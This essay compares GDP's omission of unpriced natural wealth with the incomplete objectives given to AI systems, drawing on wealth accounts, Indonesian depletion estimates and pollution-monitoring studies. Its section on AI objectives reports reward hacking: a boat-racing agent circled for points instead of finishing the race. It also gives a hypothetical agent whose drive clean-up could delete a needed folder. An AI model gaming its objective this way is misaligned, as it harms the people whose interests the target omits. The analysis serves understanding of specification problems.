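# How unmeasured goods get depleted when AI objectives omit them

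## What do GDP and AI objectives leave out?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the goods and services an economy produces in a given period. Governments, investors and journalists treat it as the main summary of how a country is doing. It omits much of what people value, including most of what nature provides free of charge, and statisticians subtract nothing from it when production uses nature up. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also work toward simplified targets. Neither the score a developer gives a system to raise nor the task a user gives it to finish covers everything those people care about. National accountants have published output figures for about eighty years, so the economy offers a long record of what happens when a simple measure stands in for a complicated set of values.

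### What GDP adds up

A steel mill sells sheet metal to a carmaker, and the carmaker sells cars. Adding the two sales together would count the steel twice. Statisticians therefore subtract from each producer's output the goods and services it bought and used up in production. The remainder is value added, and GDP is the sum of value added across the economy. Adding up final spending gives the same total. Van de Ven's *What's New in the New System of National Accounts* (2022), a training lecture by the lead editor of the latest revision of the rules, gives the formula as GDP = C + I + X − M, where C is final consumption by households and government, I is investment, X is exports and M is imports.

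GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract depreciation, the value that machines, buildings and other equipment lose over the year. Net domestic product does subtract it. But under the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, depreciation covers only things people made, so emptying an oil field doesn't lower net domestic product the way wearing out a lathe does.

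Another rule, the asset boundary, determines what the accounts count as wealth. Something is an economic asset if someone can enforce ownership of it and the owner can benefit economically from it. The OECD's guide for statisticians, *Measuring Natural Resources in the National Accounts*, explains how this rule applies to nature. Farmland and commercially viable oil fall inside the boundary. The high seas, most of the atmosphere and the timber in remote or unlogged parts of the Amazon fall outside it, so a fire in those parts of the Amazon does not change anyone's balance sheet. Whole ecosystems are also outside, although the prices of farmland and forest land reflect some of their value. Economists use the broader term natural capital for all stocks in nature that yield benefits over time, whether or not the accounts include them.

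Things outside the boundary can still matter a great deal to what is inside. In its *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* (2024), the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which manages the rulebook, proposed wording that uses rainfall and pollination as examples. Both may be vital to a country's farming, but GDP includes the crops and has no entry for either. The bees' contribution is included in the value of the crops, so a reader can't tell from GDP how the bees are doing until a harvest fails.

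GDP also makes no adjustment for externalities, the costs or benefits that one party causes and another bears. If a tannery fouls a river, the fishers downstream catch less, but the leather enters GDP at the price its buyer paid, with no deduction for the lost fish. As the OECD explains, the idea of an externality has no place in national accounting, a bookkeeping system that records transactions at the values people actually exchanged. The smaller catch does show up as lower output in fishing, but nothing in the accounts connects it to the tannery.

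### A forest sold as timber

A made-up example shows how these rules combine. A country produces $1,000 million a year and has an old forest that nobody planted or manages. One year, logging companies cut down the whole forest and sell the timber abroad for $100 million. They spend $20 million on imported fuel, pay $15 million in wages and wear out $5 million worth of machinery. The remaining $60 million is the value of the standing trees.

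GDP rises by $80 million (exports of 100 less imports of 20), to $1,080 million. Net product rises by $75 million, because it also deducts wear on the machinery. Neither figure deducts the loss of the forest. Under the 2008 rules, according to a guidance note from the UN Statistics Division, felling trees in an uncultivated forest counts as production, while the forest's growth and depletion go into a separate account for "other changes in the volume of assets", which also records earthquake losses. Accountants therefore remove the forest's $60 million value from the national balance sheet, if the country keeps one that covers forests, but don't deduct it from GDP. The 2025 rules treat depletion as a cost of production, which would cut the rise in net product to $15 million, equal to the wages, and leave the rise in GDP at $80 million.

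A year later, no trees are left to fell, and GDP drops back to $1,000 million, a fall of about 7%. This fall reflects the lost logging output, not the loss of the forest itself. GDP would fall in the same way if a loggers' strike kept every remaining tree standing.

The $60 million also covers only the part of the forest that had a buyer. The OECD lists other things a forest does, such as purifying water, filtering air, retaining carbon and giving people a place for leisure. Nobody paid for these, so even the revised net product leaves out their loss. If the towns downstream build a treatment plant to clean the water that the forest used to clean, the construction adds to GDP.

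### The early warning

The people who produced the first official US estimates of national income knew that they were leaving things out. Senator Robert La Follette urged the Senate to request the estimates, which it did in 1932. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) traces the request to the Depression and to the trouble that a lack of data had caused planners during the First World War. The US Department of Commerce responded with *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). The economist Simon Kuznets, who later won a Nobel prize, ran the study and was responsible for its text.

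Kuznets used the introduction to caution readers, in passages that Policy Research in Macroeconomics quotes at length in *GDP*, an essay on the measure's origins. The first omission he listed was the unpaid work of family members, which he assigned to family life rather than to "the business life of the nation". He also complained that users read their own notions of welfare into the number. They concluded that a 30% fall in national income meant a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with double another's income was twice as well off. Kuznets thought such statements could hold only with "a host of 'ifs'" attached. He wrote that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", a line the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP quotes in *Counting What Counts* (2026).

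Kuznets measured business because the slump had started there and the Senate wanted to manage it. The narrow measure made sense for that purpose, but the difficulty came when its use changed. According to the UN High-Level Expert Group, GDP slowly became a proxy for the well-being of society as a whole, and policymakers now rely on it to allocate resources. The group also credits growth with helping governments pay for health systems and schools, and indirectly with longer lives. GDP would never have become a proxy for welfare if the two did not move together much of the time.

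Partha Dasgupta is a Cambridge economist who led a British government review of the economics of biodiversity. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) reports his comparison of relying on GDP to running a football team that counts the goals it scores and ignores the goals it lets in. In an interview for IEMA's *Sir Partha Dasgupta on finding a natural remedy*, he gave the example of a wetland destroyed to make room for roads and buildings, which GDP shows as an increase. The football comparison illustrates the gap between gross and net well, but it slightly understates the problem, because anyone at the match can count the goals against, while much of the damage to nature has no agreed count. Dasgupta would instead judge economies by their wealth, including nature. He grants in Nautilus' *Nobody Knows the Real Price of a Forest* that wealth is still a stand-in for well-being;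 the case for using it is that the two can move in the same way without being the same thing.

### How an AI system gets its objective

An AI system is an optimizer if it searches for states of the world that score higher on some objective. As with GDP, somebody has to decide what counts toward that objective. Developers and users supply it in several ways, often in combination.

The oldest way to give an AI system an objective is to write it down. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a value to every combination of situation and action. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts the standard example of how this goes wrong. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system learned to spin in circles around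 targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

Many goals, such as a helpful answer or a considerate tone, cannot be written as a formula. Developers therefore show people samples of a system's behaviour, ask which they prefer, train a second model to predict these ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. This captures a great deal that no formula would, but it is still partial because people rate only a sample of possible behaviour and can judge only what they notice. Their ratings leave out consequences that appear a month later or affect someone who is not present.

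The third way is to tell the system what to do, and the closest parallel is a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that turn up rotten, but the two parties can leave such things out because custom and the courts will fill the gaps. An instruction to an AI agent to free up space on a shared drive is incomplete in the same way, since it doesn't mention the folder that a colleague still needs. Current language models fill many such gaps sensibly because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing what people usually mean, but the instruction itself is still incomplete.

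Why do the gaps persist? Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield line up the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts with reasons for faulty rewards, and most of them have a counterpart in the national accounts:

- Some things cost too much to include. A designer may decide that working out and coding for another contingency is not worth the effort. Unpaid housework, which leaves no invoices behind, poses a similar problem for statisticians.
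- Some things nobody thought of. OpenAI's researchers did not anticipate the circling boat.
- Some things nobody knows how to put in. A contract cannot turn on facts that no court could verify, and a reward cannot include a quality that no known technique can teach. Most of the atmosphere is outside the accounts for a comparable reason, since the asset boundary requires an owner and nobody can own it.

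Designers also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to revise the reward once they know more, as statisticians revise their rulebook about every fifteen years. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should aim for a good incomplete objective.

The parallel between GDP and AI objectives tends to hide a difference in how well people know what each measure omits. National accountants mostly know what they exclude and publish the exclusions in a manual, but the designer of a reward function often finds out what the function omits by watching the system.

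### Missing and mismeasured

A simplified goal of this kind is a proxy objective, the measurable target that an optimizer gets in place of everything its designers care about. The usual worry about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In its common form, it holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of an academic department that sets out to maximize its publication count. At first the research improves. Then people flood the journals with variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

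Goodhart's law covers three different faults that should be distinguished. Neth treats true value as depending on several features of the world. A "subset proxy" depends on only some of those features. The other two faults are errors of measurement. A proxy might include every feature but weigh them wrongly. For example, if true value is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, a designer might settle for x + y. Or a proxy might track something that nobody values in itself, chosen because it usually goes along with what people do value.

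GDP has both kinds of fault. The forest's filtering of water is missing. Defence and health spending, on the other hand, is present and counts as a plus, though the OECD notes that such "defensive" spending may not go along with higher welfare. The boat race is mostly a case of mismeasurement, with points standing in for progress around the course, and this makes the most famous example in the field a slightly awkward one for thinking about depletion. The boat did not use anything up. (The fire and collisions, if any, happened in a video game.)

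The two faults call for different repairs. Better estimates of the weights will fix a badly weighted sum, but measuring the included features more precisely will not add a missing one, just as more accurate timber prices would not add clean water to GDP. Omission carries a particular danger when the missing features compete for resources with the included ones. In the model that Neth examines, published by the AI researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in 2020, fully optimizing a subset proxy drives every omitted feature down to its lowest possible level. A standing forest looks like such a feature, because GDP counts $80 million for its timber and nothing for the forest itself.

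On that reading, the parts of the comparison pair off as follows.

| In the economy | In an AI system | What the pair has in common |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | Proxy objective | A simple figure that stands in for what people value |
| Natural capital that GDP omits | Omitted feature | People value it, and the figure does not include it |
| Economic growth | Optimization | The process that pushes the figure up |

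Two items paired in such a table could still behave quite differently, so the match needs to be tested.

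## Has economic growth used up the natural wealth it did not count?

The comparison between GDP and AI objectives can predict something only if the nature that GDP ignores shrank while output grew. Checking this requires data on stocks of natural wealth as well as on output. The World Bank's 2024 wealth report estimates comprehensive wealth for 151 countries from 1995 to 2020. Comprehensive wealth is the combined value of produced capital (machines, buildings, roads and urban land), human capital (the future earnings of the workforce), natural capital and net foreign assets.

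Over those 25 years, real GDP per person rose by about 50% and real wealth per person by 21%. The components of that wealth changed in very different ways.

| Type of capital | Share of world wealth, 2020 | Change per person, 1995–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | up about 9% |
| Produced | 32% | up 47% |
| Renewable natural (farmland, forests, fish, mangroves, hydropower) | 6% | down more than 20% |
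| Nonrenewable natural (oil, gas, coal, minerals) | 2% | down 2.5% |

Marine fish did worst of all, with a fall of more than 45% per person. In 15% of countries, GDP per person grew while wealth per person fell. (A later chapter of the same report puts the share at more than 25%, which is hard to square with its count of only 27 countries where wealth per person fell or barely changed.)

These figures appear to fit the predicted pattern. How strongly they support the prediction depends on how the Bank's staff calculated them and how dividing by population affects them.

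### Adding hectares to barrels

Adding up market values would give a misleading trend, because prices change as well as quantities. Mangroves, for example, protect coasts from storm surges. The monetary value of that protection rose steeply between 1995 and 2020, even though the area of mangrove forest shrank.

The World Bank therefore tracks physical quantities and uses money values only as weights. Its formula, called a Törnqvist volume index, takes each asset's quantity this year divided by its quantity last year, raises that ratio to the power of the asset's share of total wealth (averaged over the two years), and multiplies the results together. For a country with only farmland and oil:

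wealth ratio = (farmland ratio)^(farmland share) × (oil ratio)^(oil share)

The report gives the example of an imaginary country whose wealth consists of farmland and oil. In the first year, farmland grows 0.11%, from 50,000 to 50,056 hectares, and oil reserves fall 0.65%, from 281,000 to 279,169 barrels. Farmland makes up about 36% of wealth and oil about 64%, so the index comes to 0.9962, a 0.38% fall in real wealth. Statisticians then chain the yearly ratios into a series. Between 1995 and 2020, the country's wealth in current dollars rises from $71 billion to $252 billion, but its real wealth falls by almost 5% because the loss of oil outweighs the gain in land.

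Because of how the index is weighted, a natural good that sells for little can nearly vanish without much effect on it. Farmland accounts for 73% of the value of the world's renewable natural capital, and marine fish for less than 1%. Fish wealth fell from $54 to $29 per person, in 2019 dollars, which hardly changed the total.

### Loss and dilution

A per-person figure falls when a stock shrinks, but also when more people share the same stock. In the World Bank's figures, hydropower rose 66% in total and 23% per person, which implies that the population of the countries covered grew by about 35%. A stock that stayed the same size would therefore have fallen 26% per person.

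Renewable natural capital per person fell by less than that, and multiplying by population growth shows that the world total rose by several percent. The same calculation puts total GDP at about double its 1995 level. In the next table, the totals for fish and hydropower come from the report, and the others are its per-person figures multiplied by population growth.

| Asset | Change per person | Change in total |
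|---|---|---|
| Marine fish | down more than 45% | down more than 25% |
| Timber | down 28% | down about 3% |
| Forest products other than wood | down 27% | down about 1% |
| Water services of forests | down 26% | about level |
| Farmland and pasture | down 24% | up about 3% |
| Recreation in forests | down 18% | up about 11% |
| Oil, gas, coal and minerals | down 2.5% | up about 32% |
| Hydropower | up 23% | up 66% |

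The headline fall in renewable natural capital per person mostly reflects population growth. Fish are the clear exception, because they also declined in total. Mangroves declined in total too, but only about a third as fast.

Ethiopia and Brazil show how population growth and changes in total natural wealth combine. In Ethiopia, wealth in farmland grew by 26%, and wealth in forest services other than timber fell by 10%. Because the population doubled, they fell by 38% and 56% per person. In Brazil, where the population grew by 30%, farmland wealth grew by 4% and forest services wealth fell by 13%, which meant falls of 20% and 33% per person. The per-person figures show losses in both kinds of wealth, even though total farmland wealth grew in both countries.

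Whether to use total or per-person natural wealth depends on the good. A fishery that feeds a third more people yields less for each of them, so dividing by population makes sense. It makes less sense for clean air or a mangrove belt, which can benefit more people without benefiting anyone less. The totals matter most for judging whether growth used up nature, because population growth lowers the per-person figure even when no trees are lost.

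However, total natural capital can rise despite a good deal of destruction, because the totals include farmland. Clearing a forest to plant crops registers as a loss of one natural asset and a gain of another, and the gain is usually larger at market values. In low-income countries, farmland grew by 4% between 1995 and 2020, while forest area fell by 5%. According to the World Bank, these countries appear to be replacing forest with farmland, though its data can't confirm that the same land changed use.

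### Why the real loss is probably larger

The World Bank says its estimate of the decline in renewable natural capital is probably too low. One reason is that it counts hectares without adjusting for their condition. If a field loses its nutrients but remains a field, its volume in the index doesn't change. The damage may be partly reflected in a lower price, which reduces the land's weight in the index, but this correction is weak and applies only to land whose price reflects its condition. Meanwhile, better tractors and better-trained farmers raise the value of produced and human capital.

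Location affects the forest figures in a similar way. The value of forest recreation and water services depends on who lives nearby, and a hectare in Europe, North America or Japan is typically worth far more than one in Africa. Regrowth in a rich country can therefore outweigh the clearing of a larger area in a poor one. The world's forests shrank by nearly 36 million hectares, an area the size of Japan, over about two decades, but this loss is hard to see in the table above.

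The Bank's accounts omit some natural wealth entirely. Its staff could not value water as an asset in its own right. They also left out the carbon that forests keep out of the atmosphere, because there is no agreement on which carbon price to use or how to avoid counting the same benefit twice (a stable climate already raises the value of farmland). The accounts also omit species. Axios' *Dasgupta Review makes the case for treating the environment as an economic asset* (2021) cites estimates that species are going extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the baseline rate.

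The record is therefore a poor test of the goods that matter most to the argument, because the wealth accounts mostly omit the goods that GDP omits most completely. The assets that statisticians could measure well enough to include tend to have a market and an owner.

### Two gloomier estimates

Other estimates show steeper losses. The British government's Dasgupta Review (2021) reports that between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person doubled worldwide, human capital per person grew by about 13%, and natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. World population grew by about a third in that time, so the total stock of natural capital fell by roughly 20%.

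The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the main alternative to the World Bank's accounts. The latest edition, *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* (2023), covers 163 countries from 1990 to 2019. According to IISD's *Comprehensive Wealth Data* (2022), UNEP said at the launch that natural capital had fallen by 28% in total and 50% per person.

The Dasgupta Review took its figures from an earlier UNEP report, the *Inclusive Wealth Report 2018*, so it does not independently confirm UNEP's later estimate. The 2018 report also found that wealth per person had declined in 44 of 140 countries. The useful comparison is between UNEP, which finds a large loss of total stock, and the World Bank, which finds a small gain in renewables and a larger one in fuels and minerals.

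Much of the disagreement comes from how fossil fuels and minerals are counted. The World Bank counts proven reserves, meaning deposits that someone has found and could extract at a profit. New oil fields and better drills therefore add to natural capital, and between 1995 and 2020 such additions exceeded extraction. UNEP starts from the latest known stock and works backward, adding each year's extraction to get the previous year's figure. A discovery therefore raises the estimate for every year, and the series can only go down over time. UNEP is right geologically, since discoveries don't create new oil, but the World Bank's figure may be more useful to a finance minister planning the next decade.

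The two series also cover different years and assets. The World Bank counts hydropower, the one renewable asset that rose strongly. UNEP values assets by their estimated contribution to well-being, while the World Bank uses market prices or approximations of them. These differences don't make either series wrong, but they mean that the 40% fall in natural capital depends partly on how it was measured.

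The pattern also predates both series. In an earlier paper, Dasgupta showed that comprehensive wealth per person can fall while GDP per person and the UN's Human Development Index rise. Using what he called "rough and ready data", he found that wealth per person fell in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa between 1970 and 2000.

### Indonesia corrects its growth rate

Global averages don't show how the losses enter a country's accounts. The best-known national case is Indonesia, where GDP grew by 7.1% a year between 1971 and 1984, helped by oil exports and logging. Robert Repetto and colleagues at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, recalculated that growth in *Wasting Assets* (1989).

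They built accounts for oil, timber and the soil of Java. For oil and timber, they recorded the stock at the start of each year, added discoveries or tree growth, and subtracted extraction, harvest and clearing. They then multiplied the net change by the resource's price less the cost of getting it out. For soil, they estimated how much erosion had reduced farm yields and what the lost harvests were worth. They added the net change in all three to GDP, so that a loss counted as a deduction. On this measure, the economy grew by 4.0% a year.

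In 1984, the last year of the series, GDP was 13.5 trillion rupiah in 1973 prices. The deduction for depleted oil, timber and soil was 2.3 trillion, or 17% of GDP. Oil accounted for about 1.8 trillion, timber for 0.5 trillion and soil for less than 0.1 trillion.

The drop in Indonesia's annual growth rate from 7.1% to 4.0% when GDP is corrected for resource depletion depends heavily on the starting year. In 1971, additions to oil reserves far exceeded extraction, which lifted corrected output above GDP and gave the series a high base to grow from. If the series starts in 1972 instead, corrected growth is about 5.4% a year against 6.9% for GDP, so half of the gap disappears. In 1974, another large addition to reserves put corrected output about 36% above GDP, even though Indonesians pumped oil and felled trees as usual that year.

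The amounts deducted for depletion are much more reliable than the growth rate. Depletion came to between 8% and 24% of GDP in every year from 1975 to 1984, even without counting natural gas, coal, tin, copper and nickel. A government that treated GDP as income was therefore overestimating the country's income by a wide margin for a decade.

GDP counted the oil and logs that Indonesia extracted, whereas it leaves out clean air entirely. It omitted only the shrinking stock of oil and timber, as with the felled forest in the earlier example.

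### Growth with cleaner air and more trees

Some goods not counted in GDP have improved as economies grew. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, combined American emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020. Real GDP more than tripled over the same period.

Economists have a general hypothesis about such cases. The environmental Kuznets curve holds that pollution rises with income in poor countries, peaks, and then falls as countries get rich. The name borrows from Simon Kuznets, who had suggested a similar path for inequality. In its simplest form, researchers fit the equation

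ln(pollution) = a + b × ln(income) − c × (ln(income))²

to data from many countries. If b and c are both positive, pollution peaks where income equals e^(b/2c).

Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger gave the strongest early support to the idea that pollution eventually falls as countries grow richer. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), they compared urban air quality and river pollution across countries. Most of their indicators worsened and then improved as income rose, usually turning before a country reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. They thought conditions had improved because richer citizens demanded stricter rules, and didn't regard the improvement as automatic.

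Later work weakened the case for a general curve. David Stern and Michael Common (2001) estimated the income at which sulphur emissions start to fall. Using data from rich countries alone, they put it at about $9,000 per person, which most of those countries had already passed. The estimate rose to about $100,000 when they used data from the whole world, which in practice means that emissions keep rising with income. The curve is not much use for forecasting if its peak depends so heavily on which countries are included. In *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004), Stern concluded that there was little evidence that countries follow a common path as they grow richer.

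The individual improvements are real despite this criticism. American air did get cleaner, but that does not imply that growth will bring the same result for other goods or in other countries. Even in the United States, carbon dioxide emissions were higher in 2019 than in 1970.

Forests have also expanded in some growing economies, including Vietnam since the early 1990s. In a 2009 study of the years 1987 to 2006, Patrick Meyfroidt and Eric Lambin traced Vietnam's wood supply and found that the country had shifted logging abroad, in an amount equal to about 39% of the regrowth at home. More than half of the regrowth was still a net gain, but a national account would count all of it as a gain.

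Hydropower, the World Bank's own counterexample, is somewhat questionable because the Bank values it by the electricity that plants generate. A river doesn't count as a hydropower asset until a plant is built or well advanced in planning, so damming rivers adds to measured natural wealth. China alone, which increased its generating capacity more than sixfold, accounts for half of the global rise in value. The energy is a real benefit, but the rise reflects greater use of nature and leaves out harms such as dams blocking fish from swimming upstream.

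### Where the losses fell

The resources that were depleted were not consistently the ones the accounts leave out. Timber, oil and fish can all fall inside the asset boundary, but proven oil reserves held up while fish stocks shrank. The air over American cities improved even though most of the atmosphere lies outside the boundary.

Whether people could increase a stock is a better guide to whether it grew. The measured totals that rose most are ones that investment can increase, as when companies explore for oil or governments build dams. Farmland also expanded, sometimes by replacing forest. Wild fish stocks recover mainly when people catch fewer fish, so spending more on boats depletes them further. According to the World Bank, extra boats can maintain the catch for a while as a stock declines, until there are too few fish for more boats to help.

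The other difference is whether anything limited the damage people did. American law limited the six pollutants whose emissions fell. Fish wealth per person stayed about level in Europe and Central Asia and in Latin America, but fell by almost two-thirds in the Middle East and North Africa and in sub-Saharan Africa. Population growth explains part of that gap. The World Bank also blames overfishing and, in lower-middle-income countries, poor management of the catch. GDP leaves out the loss of wild fish stocks in all of these regions, so the omission alone cannot explain why fish wealth per person fell so much in some and not in others.

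## Did leaving nature out of the measures cause the loss?

Fishers, loggers and tannery owners are trying to make a profit, not raise GDP, so an explanation of why they use nature up has to start with profit. On one economic account, which doesn't involve statistics, fish stocks shrink and air gets dirty because nobody owns them or charges for using them. The missing price would also explain why GDP leaves them out, since GDP adds up things at the prices people pay. If so, the omission and the loss have a common cause, and adding fish to the national accounts would do little to protect them.

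### A lake that anyone can fish

A resource is under open access if anyone may take from it without paying or asking. The economist H. Scott Gordon worked out what this does to fisheries in 1954, and a made-up lake shows the logic. Running a boat costs $20,000 a year, including the crew's wages. More boats mean fewer fish for each of them. With n boats on the lake, and once the fish stock has settled, each boat's yearly catch sells for

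$100,000 − $2,000 × n

New boats keep arriving as long as a boat's catch covers its costs, which is true up to the fortieth boat. With 40 boats, each lands $20,000 worth of fish, and the total catch of $800,000 just covers the fleet's costs.

An owner of the lake would allow only 20 boats. Each would land $60,000 worth of fish, for a total of $1.2 million, leaving $800,000 after costs. The 20 boats would catch more fish in total than 40 would because the stock would be larger. Still, the crews on the open lake are acting sensibly. The fortieth boat earns its crew $20,000 and cuts the combined catch of the other 39 by $78,000, a loss its own crew doesn't bear.

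GDP would also be higher with 20 boats than with 40, because the catch is worth more and takes less fuel. A government that cared only about GDP, and could wait for the stock to recover, would therefore restrict fishing. So overfishing of this kind can't be caused by maximizing GDP too hard. Clean air is a less clear case. A factory that pays for coal and labour but not for smoke will make too much smoke, and because GDP doesn't count clean air, a government that cares only about GDP has less reason to object.

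### How to tell a missing statistic from a missing price

If missing prices are to blame, overuse should begin wherever access is free and stop when someone charges for the good or limits its use, regardless of what statisticians measure. Much of the history fits this explanation. American hunters had nearly wiped out the bison by the end of the 1880s, about half a century before Kuznets sent his national income estimates to the Senate. American air got cleaner after 1970 under laws that limited emissions, even though GDP still left out clean air.

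To show that leaving nature out of the measures caused the loss, researchers would need a case where the measure changed, prices and ownership stayed the same, and behaviour changed too. Someone accountable for the measure would also need some control over the good. Nobody has run this test on GDP, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because most countries adopted similar accounts with similar omissions.

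Pollution regulators have accidentally run something close to an experiment on this question. They measure air on some days but not others, or water in one stretch of a river but not the next. Nobody owns the air on either kind of day, so if pollution is different on unmeasured days, ownership isn't the reason.

### One day in six

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA uses readings from local monitors to decide whether a county meets the national limits on particle pollution. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and may lose federal money for highways. Many monitors draw air through a filter that a technician has to collect. This is expensive, so the EPA let hundreds of sites run only one day in six, and it published the dates a year ahead.

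Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite readings to see what the air was like on the other five days. The data cover 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. In its basic form, the comparison is a regression:

log(particles in the air) = β × (1 on an unmonitored day, 0 on a monitored day) + controls + error

The controls include the site, the season, the day of the week and the weather. Zou's estimate of β is about 0.016, so the air held about 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days. Pollution stayed flat through the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth. The average gap is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends, but the gap varied with a county's readings for the previous month. It was more than 7% when those readings had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when they were far below it.

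Three checks make this study convincing. Zou found no six-day pattern around sites that ran every day. There was also no gap around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but whose readings had no legal limit. After 490 of the sites that ran every sixth day closed, the gap around them disappeared, although the calendar continued.

It's less clear who was responsible. The EPA passes or fails a whole county, so a single factory gains little by cutting its emissions on monitored days. Local governments have more to gain, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning (which asks people to drive less, among other things) on a monitored day. But this increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Pollution gaps were also larger in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants typically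 run at about 60% of capacity and can shift their hours. Zou suspects that officials also coordinated industrial cutbacks, but could not observe this.

When monitors closed, pollution rose on what had been monitored days and hardly changed on the rest. Monitoring had therefore made the air cleaner one day in six and left it about as dirty as it would have been anyway on the other five. The air on those five days missed an improvement but was not depleted, as a forest is when loggers clear it to raise a timber figure.

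The satellite measures particles in the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe, and it passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning. These limits add noise, but it's hard to see why the noise would follow the EPA's calendar.

### When the monitor is down

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined the same question by comparing air quality at 1,187 monitoring sites when they were running and when they were not, from 2014 to 2020. It used daily estimates of fine particles from a model that combines satellite data, weather and ground readings. Fine-particle levels were about 4% higher when daily monitors were down, and about 9% higher on the off days of sites that sample every third day.

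These results point the same way as Zou's, but the two studies don't agree on where the problem is.

| How often the site samples | Zou, 2001–2013 | EPA Office of Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | No gap on the six-day calendar | 4% higher when the monitor was down |
| Every third day | Less than 0.3%, not significant | 9% higher on off days |
| Every sixth day | 1.6% higher on off days | Inconclusive |

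The figures for daily sites don't conflict, because Zou tested for a pattern on the calendar and the inspectors looked at outages. The disagreement over the other sites is harder to explain, though the network changed a lot in between, as continuous monitors replaced many of the filters.

Zou's study is the stronger of the two. The inspectors' regressions included only whether the site was running, so any difference in weather, season or location between the two sets of readings would count as an effect. They also didn't remove wildfires. The model behind their estimates was trained partly on data from ground monitors, which makes it a less independent check than a satellite. The report acknowledges most of these problems and says they may make its estimates less accurate.

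A second analysis in the report compared each site only with itself, which avoids the problem of location. Of 423 sites that sampled intermittently, 151 had significantly dirtier air when the monitors were off and only 17 had cleaner air. This is the best evidence in the report. For daily monitors the split was 22 dirtier and 24 cleaner, which suggests no pattern, though a looser statistical test found 71 dirtier and 43 cleaner. If the inspectors added the gap to their readings, 31 sites would go from meeting the annual limit to breaking it.

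The inspectors suggest that pollution could be higher when a daily monitor is down because a local agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects bad air. Agencies choose from 143 codes to explain a reading or the lack of one, and the EPA checks very few of the codes they enter. In one audit, it examined about 20 data points from an agency that would have entered some 446,000 for fine particles alone over the period. But the inspectors found no improper use of the codes, and whatever made the air bad could also cause a monitor to fail.

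In 2022, EPA staff found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites were missing a larger share of readings on high-pollution days than on other days. They found no such tendency in the network as a whole. With that many sites, some would show the pattern by chance, so the finding is little more than a reason to look more closely at particular monitors.

The EPA told the inspectors that its own analyses did not support their findings, but didn't share those analyses. It agreed to their recommendations anyway. It stopped publishing the sampling calendar and promised to have a tool by January 2026 to screen for suspicious sites.

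### Upstream and downstream

River water flows one way, so a monitoring station detects waste only from factories upstream, which makes the factories downstream a good comparison. China built a national network of these stations in the 1990s, mostly for scientific purposes. In 2003, the central government set targets for their readings and began to consider the results when promoting local officials.

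He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared factories just upstream and just downstream of 161 stations between 2000 and 2007. They plotted each outcome against distance from the station, fitted a line on either side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the station. Factories this close together should otherwise be alike, so the gap gives the effect of being on the measured side.

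In polluting industries, firms just upstream of the station discharged roughly 52% to 57% less organic pollution, measured by chemical oxygen demand (COD), the oxygen needed to break down the waste. Firms more than about five kilometres upstream were unaffected, presumably because their waste thins out before it reaches the station. Local governments also charged upstream firms more in discharge fees, even though those firms discharged less.

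Measurement alone had no apparent effect on firms' productivity. The stations were already taking readings from 2000 to 2002, and in those years upstream and downstream firms were about equally productive. A gap opened in 2003, when the readings began to affect officials' careers. The gap was small and statistically insignificant in cities where the Communist Party secretary was too old to expect promotion (the unwritten cutoff is 57).

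Cleaning up the water left upstream firms at least 24% less productive than their downstream neighbours, where productivity means output from a given amount of labour and capital. Much of the gap arose because upstream firms bought treatment equipment, which counts as capital but makes nothing to sell. Like GDP, the productivity measure leaves out clean water. According to He and colleagues, China's industrial water clean-up from 2000 to 2007 cost more than 800 billion yuan, without subtracting any benefits.

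The design can't show whether the downstream water got worse, because it measures only the difference between upstream and downstream. China's total industrial discharge of organic pollution fell by about 28% over the period, so the targets probably did some good overall while steering effort toward places where it would be measured. The firms also reported their own emissions, although the law barred officials from using those records to punish them.

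### Pollutants that nobody targeted

Officials can also neglect some pollutants in the water they are cleaning. Chen, Kahn and colleagues report in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that regulators in the Yangtze basin concentrated on chemical oxygen demand (COD), which gave local officials little reason to address petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol, which are more harmful. The rules were also stricter in some places than others, and polluting industry moved upstream, where its waste did more damage to people downstream.

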